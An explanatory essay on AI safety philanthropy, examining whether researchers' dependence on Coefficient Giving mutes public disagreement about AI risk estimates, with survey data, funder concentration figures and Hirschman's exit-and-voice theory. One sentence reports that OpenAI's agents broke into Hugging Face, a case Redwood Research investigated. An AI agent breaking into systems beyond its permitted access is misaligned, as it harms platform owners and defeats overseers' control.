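# Dependence on a dominant funder and the cost of voicing disagreement about AI risk

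## The funder, the field and the argument in dispute

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Part of the work is technical, such as testing whether a model deceives its users, and part concerns law and policy. Researchers also estimate how likely such harm is, and their estimates range from near zero to near certainty.

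Companies, governments and philanthropies pay for AI safety research. The firms that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety researchers, and some governments run institutes that examine the firms' models. Much of the rest depends on a few philanthropies. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It investigates possible grants and recommends them to donors, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It justifies its funding by arguing that competition leads companies to underinvest in safety, because the rewards for a more capable system come quickly and go to the company, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people.

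The question is whether dependence on a dominant funder changes what researchers say. A researcher who depends on grants might think the prevailing estimates of AI risk are too high, or too low, and keep quiet for fear of losing the next grant. If many researchers do this, outsiders who rely on the field's judgment get a distorted view of the danger.

### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to recommend charities whose work rests on strong evidence. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, to consider giving opportunities of any kind, with Good Ventures as its partner. Karnofsky (2017) explains in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that GiveWell advised many individual donors, while the new project served a few very rich ones and was comfortable with debatable judgement calls. In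 2014 the partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that they wanted a name people would not associate with only one of them.

On 1 June 2017 the project left GiveWell and became a limited liability company. The company employed staff and recommended grants, which others paid. Since the project began, Good Ventures had covered most of its running costs and most of its grants, according to GiveWell. The two organisations still have ties, with Tuna on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient Giving's, according to a GiveWell (2017) page updated in December 2025.

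Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few other philanthropists were interested. The field was so small that most of the money went into training people and starting research centres. For example, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the organisation's 2019 grant of $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 scholars at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and they make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. So the funder's reach extends to people who no longer need its grants. Its giving for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

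The organisation took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. For most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), and many outsiders treated the two as the same thing. The new name was meant to signal that other donors were welcome. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from such donors in 2024, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his later letter that the figure for 2025 was over $200 million. Total giving across all causes passed $1 billion that year, so roughly four fifths still came from Good Ventures. Tuna also chairs the board of the company whose staff recommend the grants, and Moskovitz sits on it (Coefficient Giving, *Our Structure*).

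### How a grant passes from staff to donor

A grant usually begins with one member of staff, the grant investigator, typically a programme officer who handles giving in a particular area. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages:

1. The investigator finds a possible grantee, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Some of the organisation's funds skip this step.
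2. If those colleagues agree, the investigator looks into the case in depth. This commonly takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the candidate's time.
3. The investigator sends a fuller write-up to a manager and senior leadership, who decide whether to approve the grant conditionally, often within two weeks.
4. Coefficient Giving formally recommends the grant to a body that can pay it, such as the Good Ventures Foundation. That body makes its legal checks and takes the formal decision.
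5. After payment the investigator checks in from time to time, commonly every six months. A renewal requires a new investigation.

More than 99.5% of the grants that receive conditional approval are later paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked for a delay or a cancellation. In practice, then, staff and leadership decide in the third stage whether a researcher gets the money. But the figure is weak evidence of how much influence the donors have, because it covers only proposals that the staff chose to send forward. It excludes any idea that an investigator drops early because Good Ventures would dislike it.

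Staff find most grantees themselves and only occasionally run open calls, so a researcher they never approach receives no refusal or explanation that could be examined. Individual staff do have some room to fund work their superiors doubt. Certain senior staff may recommend grants from a small discretionary pool without the standard approval. Under an older set of Open Philanthropy rules, up to 40% of a programme officer's portfolio could be grants that Karnofsky and Tuna could imagine supporting but might not find persuasive, and up to another 10% could be grants they could not imagine supporting.

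### What an estimate of AI risk contains

A usable estimate of AI risk has a probability, an outcome and a date. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, gave all three in September 2026 when he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. It is easy to get one of these wrong when repeating an estimate. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes the remark correctly, but the summary at the top of the article gives the period as "this decade", which makes the deadline about six years earlier.

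*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a literature review, warns that many experts give no timeframe, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe.

The most cited survey of researchers also has no date in its main question. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. It published its latest round in September 2026, almost two years after collecting the answers in December 2024. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was about 18%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, as Hanania points out in *Which Experts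 Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, and some respondents answered 100%. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts drew on.

A second group of forecasters had to name dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting), asked between May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. It also fixed how fast AI would advance up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

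| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The outcome and the panel are the same in every cell, yet the highest figure is 125 times the lowest. The estimates also vary with the outcome. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports judgements from 272 experts on the chance of harm within five years on a scale such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Those experts gave at least a 10% chance of such harm from each of 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk if development went on as usual.

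Two people who both put the risk at 10% may agree on very little, because they may mean different outcomes over different periods. For Hubinger, 10% is a lower bound for extinction within a decade. For the median researcher, it is an undated guess about extinction or disempowerment. For the panel, it is the chance of mass death by 2100 in a fast-moving world.

Wording also has large effects. Respondents to an AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects and the selection of respondents among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

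Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 researcher survey, where the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and the two years between the surveys.

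Estimates from named individuals vary even more widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at 0%, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two long-standing writers on AI danger, at almost 100%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports from a series of filmed interviews that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a number he finds absurdly high. All of these people chose to give a figure, so their estimates show the range of opinion but not its distribution.

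*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety, which may account for part of the wide gap between experts' views on AI risk. Uncertainty accounts for more of it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, traced about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

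### Dissent from below and from above

The prevailing estimate is thus a range, and a researcher can disagree with it in either direction. Low-estimate dissent is the view that AI risk is smaller than the prevailing estimates, and high-estimate dissent is the view that it is larger or nearer. How a person's estimate is classified depends on the group it is compared with. Someone who says 10% gives the median answer of the researchers AI Impacts polled, but would have been a sceptic in that Harvard audience.

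The cost of speaking depends on what estimate a researcher believes the funder holds, and outsiders have some clues about this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy for years and left in 2024, at 50%. Berger writes in his letter that he was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that people who expected human-level AI soon have since predicted better than he did. He also writes that the organisation backs a range of approaches and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. Views that sounded alarmist to its leadership a few years ago may now sound ordinary, and doubts that were once common there may have become awkward to express.

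If critics who think the risk is tiny are right, the case for the whole programme of grants weakens. If the risk is instead larger or nearer than the funder thinks, the case for spending grows stronger, though particular grants may look misguided. Neither view settles what AI policy should be. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents preferred faster AI development over the next five years, 34% preferred slower development, and 29% liked the current pace.

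### The argument in five premises

The worry about dependence can be set out as follows.

1. Many researchers depend on one funder.
2. They expect public disagreement to lower their chance of funding.
3. The loss they expect exceeds what they would gain by speaking.
4. So some disagreement stays private.
5. So visible agreement overstates real agreement.

The last two are conclusions as much as premises, but one could check each by itself. The argument does not require that a funder has ever punished anyone.

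Dependence is the easiest part of the argument to check against records. Grant lists and budgets show who pays whom, but not whether other donors would step in if the main one withdrew. A funder is dominant only if most of its grantees could not replace its money, so evidence of dominance has to cover alternative donors as well as grants.

Researchers' own testimony is the most direct evidence of whether they expect to be penalized for disagreeing, and they may be franker when anonymous. A chilling effect is silence caused by fear of a penalty, even if nobody would impose one. Grant decisions can help show whether the fear is accurate, but they are hard to interpret because a dissenter may have been rejected for a weak proposal, or funded despite dissenting because the proposal was unusually strong. A fair comparison would be between dissenters and colleagues with similar records who kept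 quiet.

The premise about loss and gain can be written as an inequality. Let p be the chance of a grant that a researcher expects if she stays silent, q the chance if she speaks up, G what the grant is worth to her beyond her best alternative, and B what she hopes to gain by speaking. She does better by staying silent when (p − q) × G is greater than B. If speaking would cut her chance from 60% to 50%, and the grant is worth $100,000 more to her than the next-best option, her expected loss is $10,000. This is the funding part of her cost of voice ("voice" is the economist Albert Hirschman's term for speaking up), and lost friends or job offers would add to it. If another funder would pay her just as well, G is zero and the loss disappears, which is why the argument starts from dependence. Nobody can observe these quantities directly, but researchers' conduct gives hints. A researcher who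 publishes under a pseudonym, or waits until she has left a grant-funded post, acts as if the loss were large, whereas one who dissents under her own name while living on grants has judged it worth bearing.

To show that disagreement stays private, one would want to compare what the same people say in confidence and in public. The AI Impacts survey cannot show this, because it sampled published authors regardless of who paid them and did not compare their answers with their public statements. Even a clear gap would need explaining, since people also keep quiet because they are busy, distrust their own numbers, or have an employer who forbids them to talk.

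Selection could also explain why grantees agree. A funder may choose people who already share its view, or attract them, as the Harvard event attracted an audience with high estimates. In that case nobody has changed what they say, and the agreement is real but a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Distinguishing selection from silence about disagreement requires knowing what grantees thought before they had grants and what people without grants think.

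Silence can narrow the range of public estimates without shifting their average. If researchers who put the risk at 1% and researchers who put it at 50% both hold back, the public sees estimates clustered around 10%. Their average may be about right, but their range is far too narrow. If only one group holds back, the average shifts too.

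## What makes a funder dominant

Whether relying on Coefficient Giving makes dissent costly depends on G, the value of a grant beyond the researcher's best alternative. G depends on who else would fund the researcher, so the organisation's size is only a rough guide to it.

People may call a funder dominant by any of three measures. Market share is the funder's share of all the money that goes into a field. Budget share is its share of one grantee's income. Replaceability is whether someone else would pay if the funder stopped. A funder can be dominant by one measure and not by another. A university laboratory that gets a tenth of its income from Coefficient Giving can do without that money, however large Coefficient Giving's share of the field. A newcomer whose only income is a $20,000 grant depends entirely on its funder, but she can apply to several other organisations that make grants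 of that size.

Redwood Research looks dependent by every measure. It is a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the grant at more than $70 million over two years, which would be about $36 million a year. Besides Coefficient Giving, only one funder in the bulletin gave more than $36 million to the entire AI safety field in 2025.

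### Monopsony and the replacement test

Economists call a market with one buyer and many sellers a monopsony. The textbook case is a town with a single employer. Workers who dislike the wage cannot take a job across the street, so the employer can pay them less than their work is worth and keep most of them. How much less depends on how readily they leave. Let w be the wage, v the value of what one more worker produces, and e the percentage by which the workforce shrinks when the wage falls by 1%. An employer who wants the highest profit then pays

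w = v × e / (1 + e).

If e is 9, workers get 90% of what they produce. If e is 1, they get half.

Coefficient Giving's market power would show in the terms of a grant other than pay, such as which questions a researcher works on, how long she waits for an answer, and perhaps what she feels free to say in public. It would not show in low pay, because a foundation has no profit to maximise and Coefficient Giving has been trying to spend more. But even a funder with a huge market share can impose little on grantees who would leave as soon as the terms got worse.

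Whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew is a more useful test of dominance than whether the field has only one funder. AI safety has at least a dozen other funders, so it is not a pure monopsony. But a nonprofit with a $2 million budget, $1.4 million of it from its main funder, would pass the test only if another funder were able and willing to give more than $1 million a year. Many donors giving $50,000 each would not be enough, even if they held a great deal of money in total.

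The word "majority" makes this test a little too strict. Seven donors giving $200,000 each would also fill the gap, and the nonprofit would be freer than before because no single donor could force it to close by withdrawing. But seven applications take far more work than one, and seven donors rarely decide at the same time, so the test is still a fair guide to what a grantee would go through.

A grantee can't tell whether a funder is dominant without looking for other funders. A comparable rule in US competition law sometimes lets a failing company sell itself to a close competitor if no better buyer exists. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes the case of Fairfield Medical Center, an Ohio hospital that was losing money and had agreed to join a large competitor. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission asked it to look further. Several buyers came forward, and a hospital system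 from outside the area agreed to take it over. Likewise, a grantee who has never asked other funders may be wrong to think there is no alternative.

It also matters whether one grantee loses its money or all of them do. If Coefficient Giving had left AI safety altogether in 2025, the other funders in Manifund's bulletin would have had to give about 3.6 times as much as they did to keep total funding level, which they could not have done. But people who lose funding for speaking out lose it one at a time. Replacing one person's $100,000 grant would take less than a tenth of 1% of what those other funders gave that year. She would still have to persuade one of them, which will be harder if they take the lost grant as a bad sign.

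A large organisation can come to depend on one funder because few others can give as much as it needs. Timaeus, a research group, began in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people, according to Manifund's *regranting in 2026 now more than ever*. All four, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, were regrantors, individuals who recommend grants through Manifund on their own judgement. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant ever. Many people could have provided the initial $143,000, but apart from Coefficient Giving, only two funders in the bulletin expect to give at least $160 million to the whole field in 2026.

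### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how concentrated a market is among a few participants. It is the sum of the participants' squared percentage shares, so large shares count for much more than small ones. A market with a single funder scores 100², or 10,000, while one with ten funders of equal size scores ten times 10², or 1,000. Albert Hirschman, who later wrote about exit and voice, devised his version in the 1940s to study how trade made small countries dependent on large ones.

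The bulletin has enough figures for a rough calculation. Manifund, which makes grants itself, compiles them from public grant lists, job advertisements and private messages. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightcone Commons ask panels of part-time evaluators to recommend grants to their donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) fills urgent gaps. The amounts below are in millions of dollars and come from the edition of 1 November 2026. The shares and squares are calculated from them.

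| Funder | 2025 | Share | Share squared | 2026 (expected) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 5,218 | 1,000 | 54.0% | 2,916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 0 | 250 | 13.5% | 182 |
| Longview | 60 | 10.6% | 112 | 200 | 10.8% | 117 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 28 | 100 | 5.4% | 29 |
| Astralis | blank | – | – | 100 | 5.4% | 29 |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 38 | 64 | 3.5% | 12 |
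| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 0 | 45 | 2.4% | 6 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6% | 7 | 40 | 2.2% | 5 |
| Five smaller funders, squared separately | 17 | 3.0% | 4 | 53 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Total | 566 | | about 5,400 | 1,852 | | about 3,300 |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, and the index falls from about 5,400 to about 3,300. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized funders, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, which Mondaq still treats as current in autumn 2026, class a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The agencies set that threshold for judging mergers between firms, so it is only a rough comparison here, but AI safety philanthropy is far above it in both years.

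### How much the figures can bear

Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 is fairly robust. The $409 million is the sum of two public grant lists, which are incomplete. Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building, more than the $324 million its database shows for its whole AI fund. Using the larger number raises its share to about 74%. The $409 million could also be too high, because $85 million of it comes from a second fund, whose name refers to global catastrophic risks in general, and some of that money may have nothing to do with AI. Other funders' grants are also undercounted. Astralis has no figure for 2025, although it paid out money early on, and the bulletin's table omits the Future of Life Institute, which made $7 million in grants. Dropping the second fund entirely, allowing $20 million for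 Astralis and adding the Future of Life Institute still leaves a share of about 64%.

The 2026 column is much less reliable, because it is mostly plans and guesses. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is an allocation to catastrophic risks of all kinds. Its public lists showed only $287 million for the year by mid-October, though they omitted the grant to Resolution. In March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, since staff might spend their time helping to create new organisations instead. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million covers everything it funds, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based on a June statement that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and by November it had not published a list of them.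 For funders with incomplete records, Manifund sometimes extrapolates from part of a year. Manifund says that AI did most of the sorting by cause in Trace, its larger database of grants, and that Trace's totals for funders who do not report are best guesses.

These doubts mean the 2026 result could be higher or lower. If only $600 million of Coefficient Giving's allocation went to AI safety and everyone else met their targets, its share would be 41% and the index about 2,300. If it spent the full $1 billion and the OpenAI Foundation's money did not arrive, its share would be 62% and the index about 4,200. Both index values are still above 1,800. Concentration has probably fallen, but nobody can yet say with confidence by how much.

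Some of the money also appears twice. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. These sums are too small to change the index much, but some funders that look like alternatives depend on the funder they would have to replace.

SFF distributed the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, from its founding in 2019, so a researcher who had fallen out with Coefficient Giving could treat it as a separate source. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second funder. He is paying $29 million (46%) of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round. He is also one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons, giving about $5 million to its opening round, according to its launch announcement. Adding these amounts to Coefficient Giving's total would raise its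 share for 2026 by only about two percentage points.

When SFF's evaluators recommend who should get Moskovitz's money, the effect on a researcher depends on whose displeasure she fears. If she worries about the staff of Coefficient Giving, the arrangement makes his money more accessible to her. One of the evaluators for Lightcone Commons is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate of the danger is close to 100%, so an applicant is unlikely to be marked down there for dissenting with a high estimate. If she worries about Moskovitz himself, she has fewer independent alternatives than the list of names suggests.

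The funders also share people. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient Giving until 2025, sits on the advisory board of an AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. So does JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF. Michael Belinsky led that programme until July 2026, when he left for the OpenAI Foundation. Such overlaps are to be expected in a field this small, and they may help funders avoid paying for the same thing twice. But they also allow a researcher's reputation with one funder to carry over to another. A concentration index does not capture this because it counts each funder as a separate decision-maker.

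### Technical research, policy and field-building

None of these totals includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Counting that spending makes Coefficient Giving's share of technical research funding much smaller. If, for illustration, the companies together spent $500 million a year, Coefficient Giving's $157 million for 2025 would be at most 24% of the combined total, and its $46 million for 2024 would have been at most 8%. This objection to calling Coefficient Giving dominant was therefore stronger before its technical giving tripled, but it still matters. Coefficient Giving reports that it competes for recruits with company safety jobs that can pay millions of dollars a year.

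A researcher gets company money, though, by becoming an employee, and her employer then has its own views about what she publishes. If she wants to stay independent, she has to look for money that outsiders can apply for, and there is a fair amount of it in technical research. Schmidt Sciences runs grant competitions for academics. AI Forge, a joint programme of two US government research agencies, offers university teams about $1.5 million for a year's work. A pooled fund at the UK's AI Security Institute holds over £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power valued at $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. Academics with a laboratory and a salary can use most of these sources, but a researcher without a university post can use few of them.

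Policy work has fewer possible funders. A group that wants stricter rules for AI companies cannot easily take those companies' money, and it may lose credibility if its donors own shares in them. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default give any shares from their investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that the companies' fortunes do not affect their policy funding. Longview described US policy advocacy as underfunded when it reported on its own support for such work in 2025. Astralis funds AI governance work in Europe and Asia but does not accept unsolicited funding requests.

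Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. A policy researcher who thinks Coefficient Giving is too relaxed about the danger of AI can therefore apply to SFF, but one who thinks the danger is exaggerated would probably have less success there. The bulletin does not break down its totals by kind of work, so it cannot be used to calculate any funder's share of policy funding, but policy researchers clearly have fewer alternative funders than technical researchers do.

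Coefficient Giving is probably strongest in field-building, which covers training programmes, fellowships and grants for people changing career. It committed $351 million in 2025, including $157 million for technical safety. That leaves about $194 million for field-building and security, if the two figures define technical work in the same way. The other funders in the table together gave about $157 million that year for all kinds of AI safety work.

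Individuals also had fewer alternatives for a time. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants, made 100 to 200 a year until 2024, but only 20 are publicly recorded for 2025. It closed in August 2026. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee. BlueDot has filled much of the gap. It had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November, almost all of them in 2026, and in September it took over Coefficient Giving's career grants programme. BlueDot decides those applications itself, but more than a third of the money it has raised, $25.6 million of $71 million, came from Coefficient Giving.

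Small grants are also hard to get. According to *find funding fast*, a few large funds distribute most AI safety money privately, and smaller grants get the least attention. When grantmaking.ai, a new public scheme, offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications and funded 33, about one in 18. A newcomer who loses her grant can apply to several places, but they may well all turn her down for reasons unrelated to her opinions, so G may be nearly the whole value of the grant for her.

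### The new money of 2026

People who own shares in AI companies could change this more than anyone else. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in autumn 2026, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If the founders spent 1% of that $112 billion each year on AI safety, they would outspend Coefficient Giving's 2026 allocation to catastrophic risks.

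No one is obliged to donate. Sataua (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, that Anthropic's own filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Her estimate of the pledge's value was $32 billion lower than the one reported a month later because she used the last private share price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, adds that the value of the company's programme to match employees' gifts, at up to three to one, also depends on the share price. The pledges do not name AI safety as their purpose, and charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for the same money.

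The OpenAI Foundation already has money to give, but few safety researchers can apply for it. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and "AI resilience" is one of its three priority programmes. In November 2026, that programme had three publicly named staff and no way for AI safety researchers to apply. Much of the Foundation's other giving mentions AI but does not fund safety research. In October, for example, it announced $50 million for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The recipients provide local services, arts and journalism, and can use the money to explore how AI could help.

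Even with many new donors, funding decisions could stay concentrated. People who become rich suddenly tend to want advice, and Coefficient Giving enlarged its team for working with other donors from two people to ten in about a year. In October 2026 it appointed a managing director to expand its advisory work for major philanthropists. If Anthropic's employees give through Coefficient Giving, the money comes from more people but the same staff choose the grantees. If they set up their own foundations, researchers gain real alternatives, though from donors whose wealth depends on an AI company. At least one funder, Astralis, considers that dependence serious enough that it refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

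The smaller new funders have so far done more for people seeking grants. In September 2026, Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund that accepts applications at any time and aims to respond within 21 days. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute about $45 million from its first round and hopes to run a round every month. Either could replace a modest grant but could not support an organisation the size of Redwood. The Anthropic shareholders who could do so mostly have to wait, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

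## Hirschman on voice where exit is scarce

A researcher who cannot replace her main grant is stuck with her funder. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard analysis of what people do when they are stuck. It examines how customers, members and citizens respond when firms, organisations and states get worse. Some leave, which Hirschman called exit, and others stay and complain, which he called voice. His dictionary entry *Exit and voice* (2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. People can do both, for example by complaining for a year and then leaving.

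Hirschman wanted economists to take voice more seriously. Milton Friedman had argued for school vouchers because they would let parents express their views directly, by moving their children to another school. As Schoppa recounts in *Taking Voice Seriously*, Hirschman replied that the direct way for parents to express their views is to state them.

Hirschman's most surprising claim was that a monopoly's customers could be the best protection against a decline in its service, because they have nowhere else to go and can only complain. If the same holds in AI safety, dependence on one funder should make researchers voice disagreement more.

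### The Nigerian railways and the lazy monopoly

The idea came from Nigeria, where Hirschman studied the railways in the 1960s. They were losing freight to lorries, even peanuts, a bulky crop that had to travel some 800 miles from the north to the ports, a distance over which trains should have had the advantage. Hirschman found local reasons for the lorries' success, but these did not explain why the railway's managers left glaring faults uncorrected for years while a competitor took their customers.

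Hirschman concluded that competition from lorries was part of the railway's problem. The managers expected the national treasury to cover their losses, so losing customers did not frighten them. Public anger might have, but the shippers who minded bad service most were the first to switch to lorries, and then had little reason to fight for a better railway. Hirschman had no similar railway without road competition to compare this one with, so the case illustrates his argument but is weak evidence for it.

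The argument depends on who leaves first. When quality falls, the customers who care most about it may be the first to leave, whereas a price rise drives away those who barely thought the product worth buying. If a state school gets worse, for example, the parents who take education most seriously may move their children to private schools, and the school then loses the people most likely to demand improvement.

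Hirschman called an organisation that benefits when its most troublesome customers leave a lazy monopoly. A textbook monopolist wants to keep its customers and make as much profit from them as it can. A lazy monopoly prefers a quiet life, so a little competition helps it by drawing the troublesome customers away. Rulers can use emigration in the same way. In a follow-up article that shares the book's main title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1974) suggests that Fidel Castro let hundreds of thousands of Cubans leave because he wanted little dissent but did not want an all-powerful secret police. Cuba lost more skilled people as a result than Castro had expected.

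Like the Nigerian railways, Coefficient Giving does not depend for its income on keeping the people it serves. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, whether or not its grantees are content, so it loses no income when an unhappy grantee leaves. If the people who disagree most with a funder drift away, its staff will hear less disagreement, even if they would like to hear more. This can happen even if the funder is not lazy, and Coefficient Giving does not look lazy, given that it more than tripled its technical safety grants in a year.

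### Why scarce exit should produce more voice

In part of his argument, Hirschman treats voice as a residual, meaning that it comes from those who have not exited. Suppose 100 shippers are unhappy with a railway, and a quarter of those who stay with it complain. If 60 switch to lorries, 40 stay and 10 of them complain. If only 20 can switch, 80 stay and 20 complain, so complaints double even though the shippers who stay are no more likely to complain. If none can switch, 25 complain. The real effect may be larger, because the shippers who switch tend to be the ones who would have complained loudest.

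Hirschman thought protests about bad goods and services were louder in poorer countries because shoppers there had fewer brands to choose from. In rich countries, he wrote, a dissatisfied customer quietly buys something else.

People also weigh voice against leaving. A shipper, for example, might gain $1,000 a year from a better railway and think that complaining has a one in five chance of working. If complaining would take time and effort worth $50, it is worth $200 minus $50, or $150, to her. She will switch to lorries if they would save her $300, but stay and complain if they would save her only $100. She may also complain first and keep the lorries in reserve, since it is easier to leave after complaining than to influence an organisation after leaving it. Her chance of success matters as much as the price of lorries. It is higher if the railway has six big customers and has to listen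 to each of them than if it has 60,000 small ones and can ignore almost anyone.

People have more incentive to voice complaints when they have few ways to leave, but Hirschman also saw that the possibility of leaving gives those complaints force. A manager who knows that a customer can go elsewhere has a reason to answer her complaint. Hirschman never worked out how hard leaving must be for one effect to outweigh the other, and Schoppa notes that critics have long found the framework difficult to apply for this reason.

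Hirschman later collected some evidence that people with fewer exits speak up more. In 1966 the political scientists John Orbell and Toru Uno surveyed residents of Columbus, Ohio, about problems in their neighbourhoods. Black residents were more likely to respond with political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas, and Hirschman's explanation was that segregated housing made it harder for them to move. In Italy before the First World War, provinces with little emigration had high socialist votes and militant labour movements, and provinces with a lot of emigration had the reverse. J. S. MacDonald, who found this pattern, attributed it to differences in how people held and farmed land, so emigration may have calmed politics less than the pattern suggests. Both studies also concern large groups with a shared grievance, whereas a grantee usually faces her funder alone.

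### When speaking is a benefit

The book treats speaking up as a chore that takes time, effort and perhaps money. Hirschman changed his mind after the protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings of students at Kent State University in 1970, because many of the protesters plainly did not find taking part a chore.

Hirschman's explanation starts from the usual economic account of why people stay out of politics. Everyone benefits from a better policy, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each person is tempted to let others do the work. The same temptation exists in a research field. If the prevailing estimates of AI risk are wrong, everyone who relies on them gains when someone corrects them, but that person alone bears the cost of voice.

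On the other hand, Hirschman adds that someone who cares about a public goal may find striving for it the next best thing to having it. Even if the effort fails, she will know that she took part, so for her the effort is part of the reward. He expects this mainly where the public interest is at stake. Customers who dislike the taste of a food product will buy another, but a health hazard will make some of them protest. Similarly, Wall Street's rule was that shareholders who disliked the management should sell, but universities that objected around 1970 to companies' conduct on pollution or racial discrimination generally kept their shares and pressed for change.

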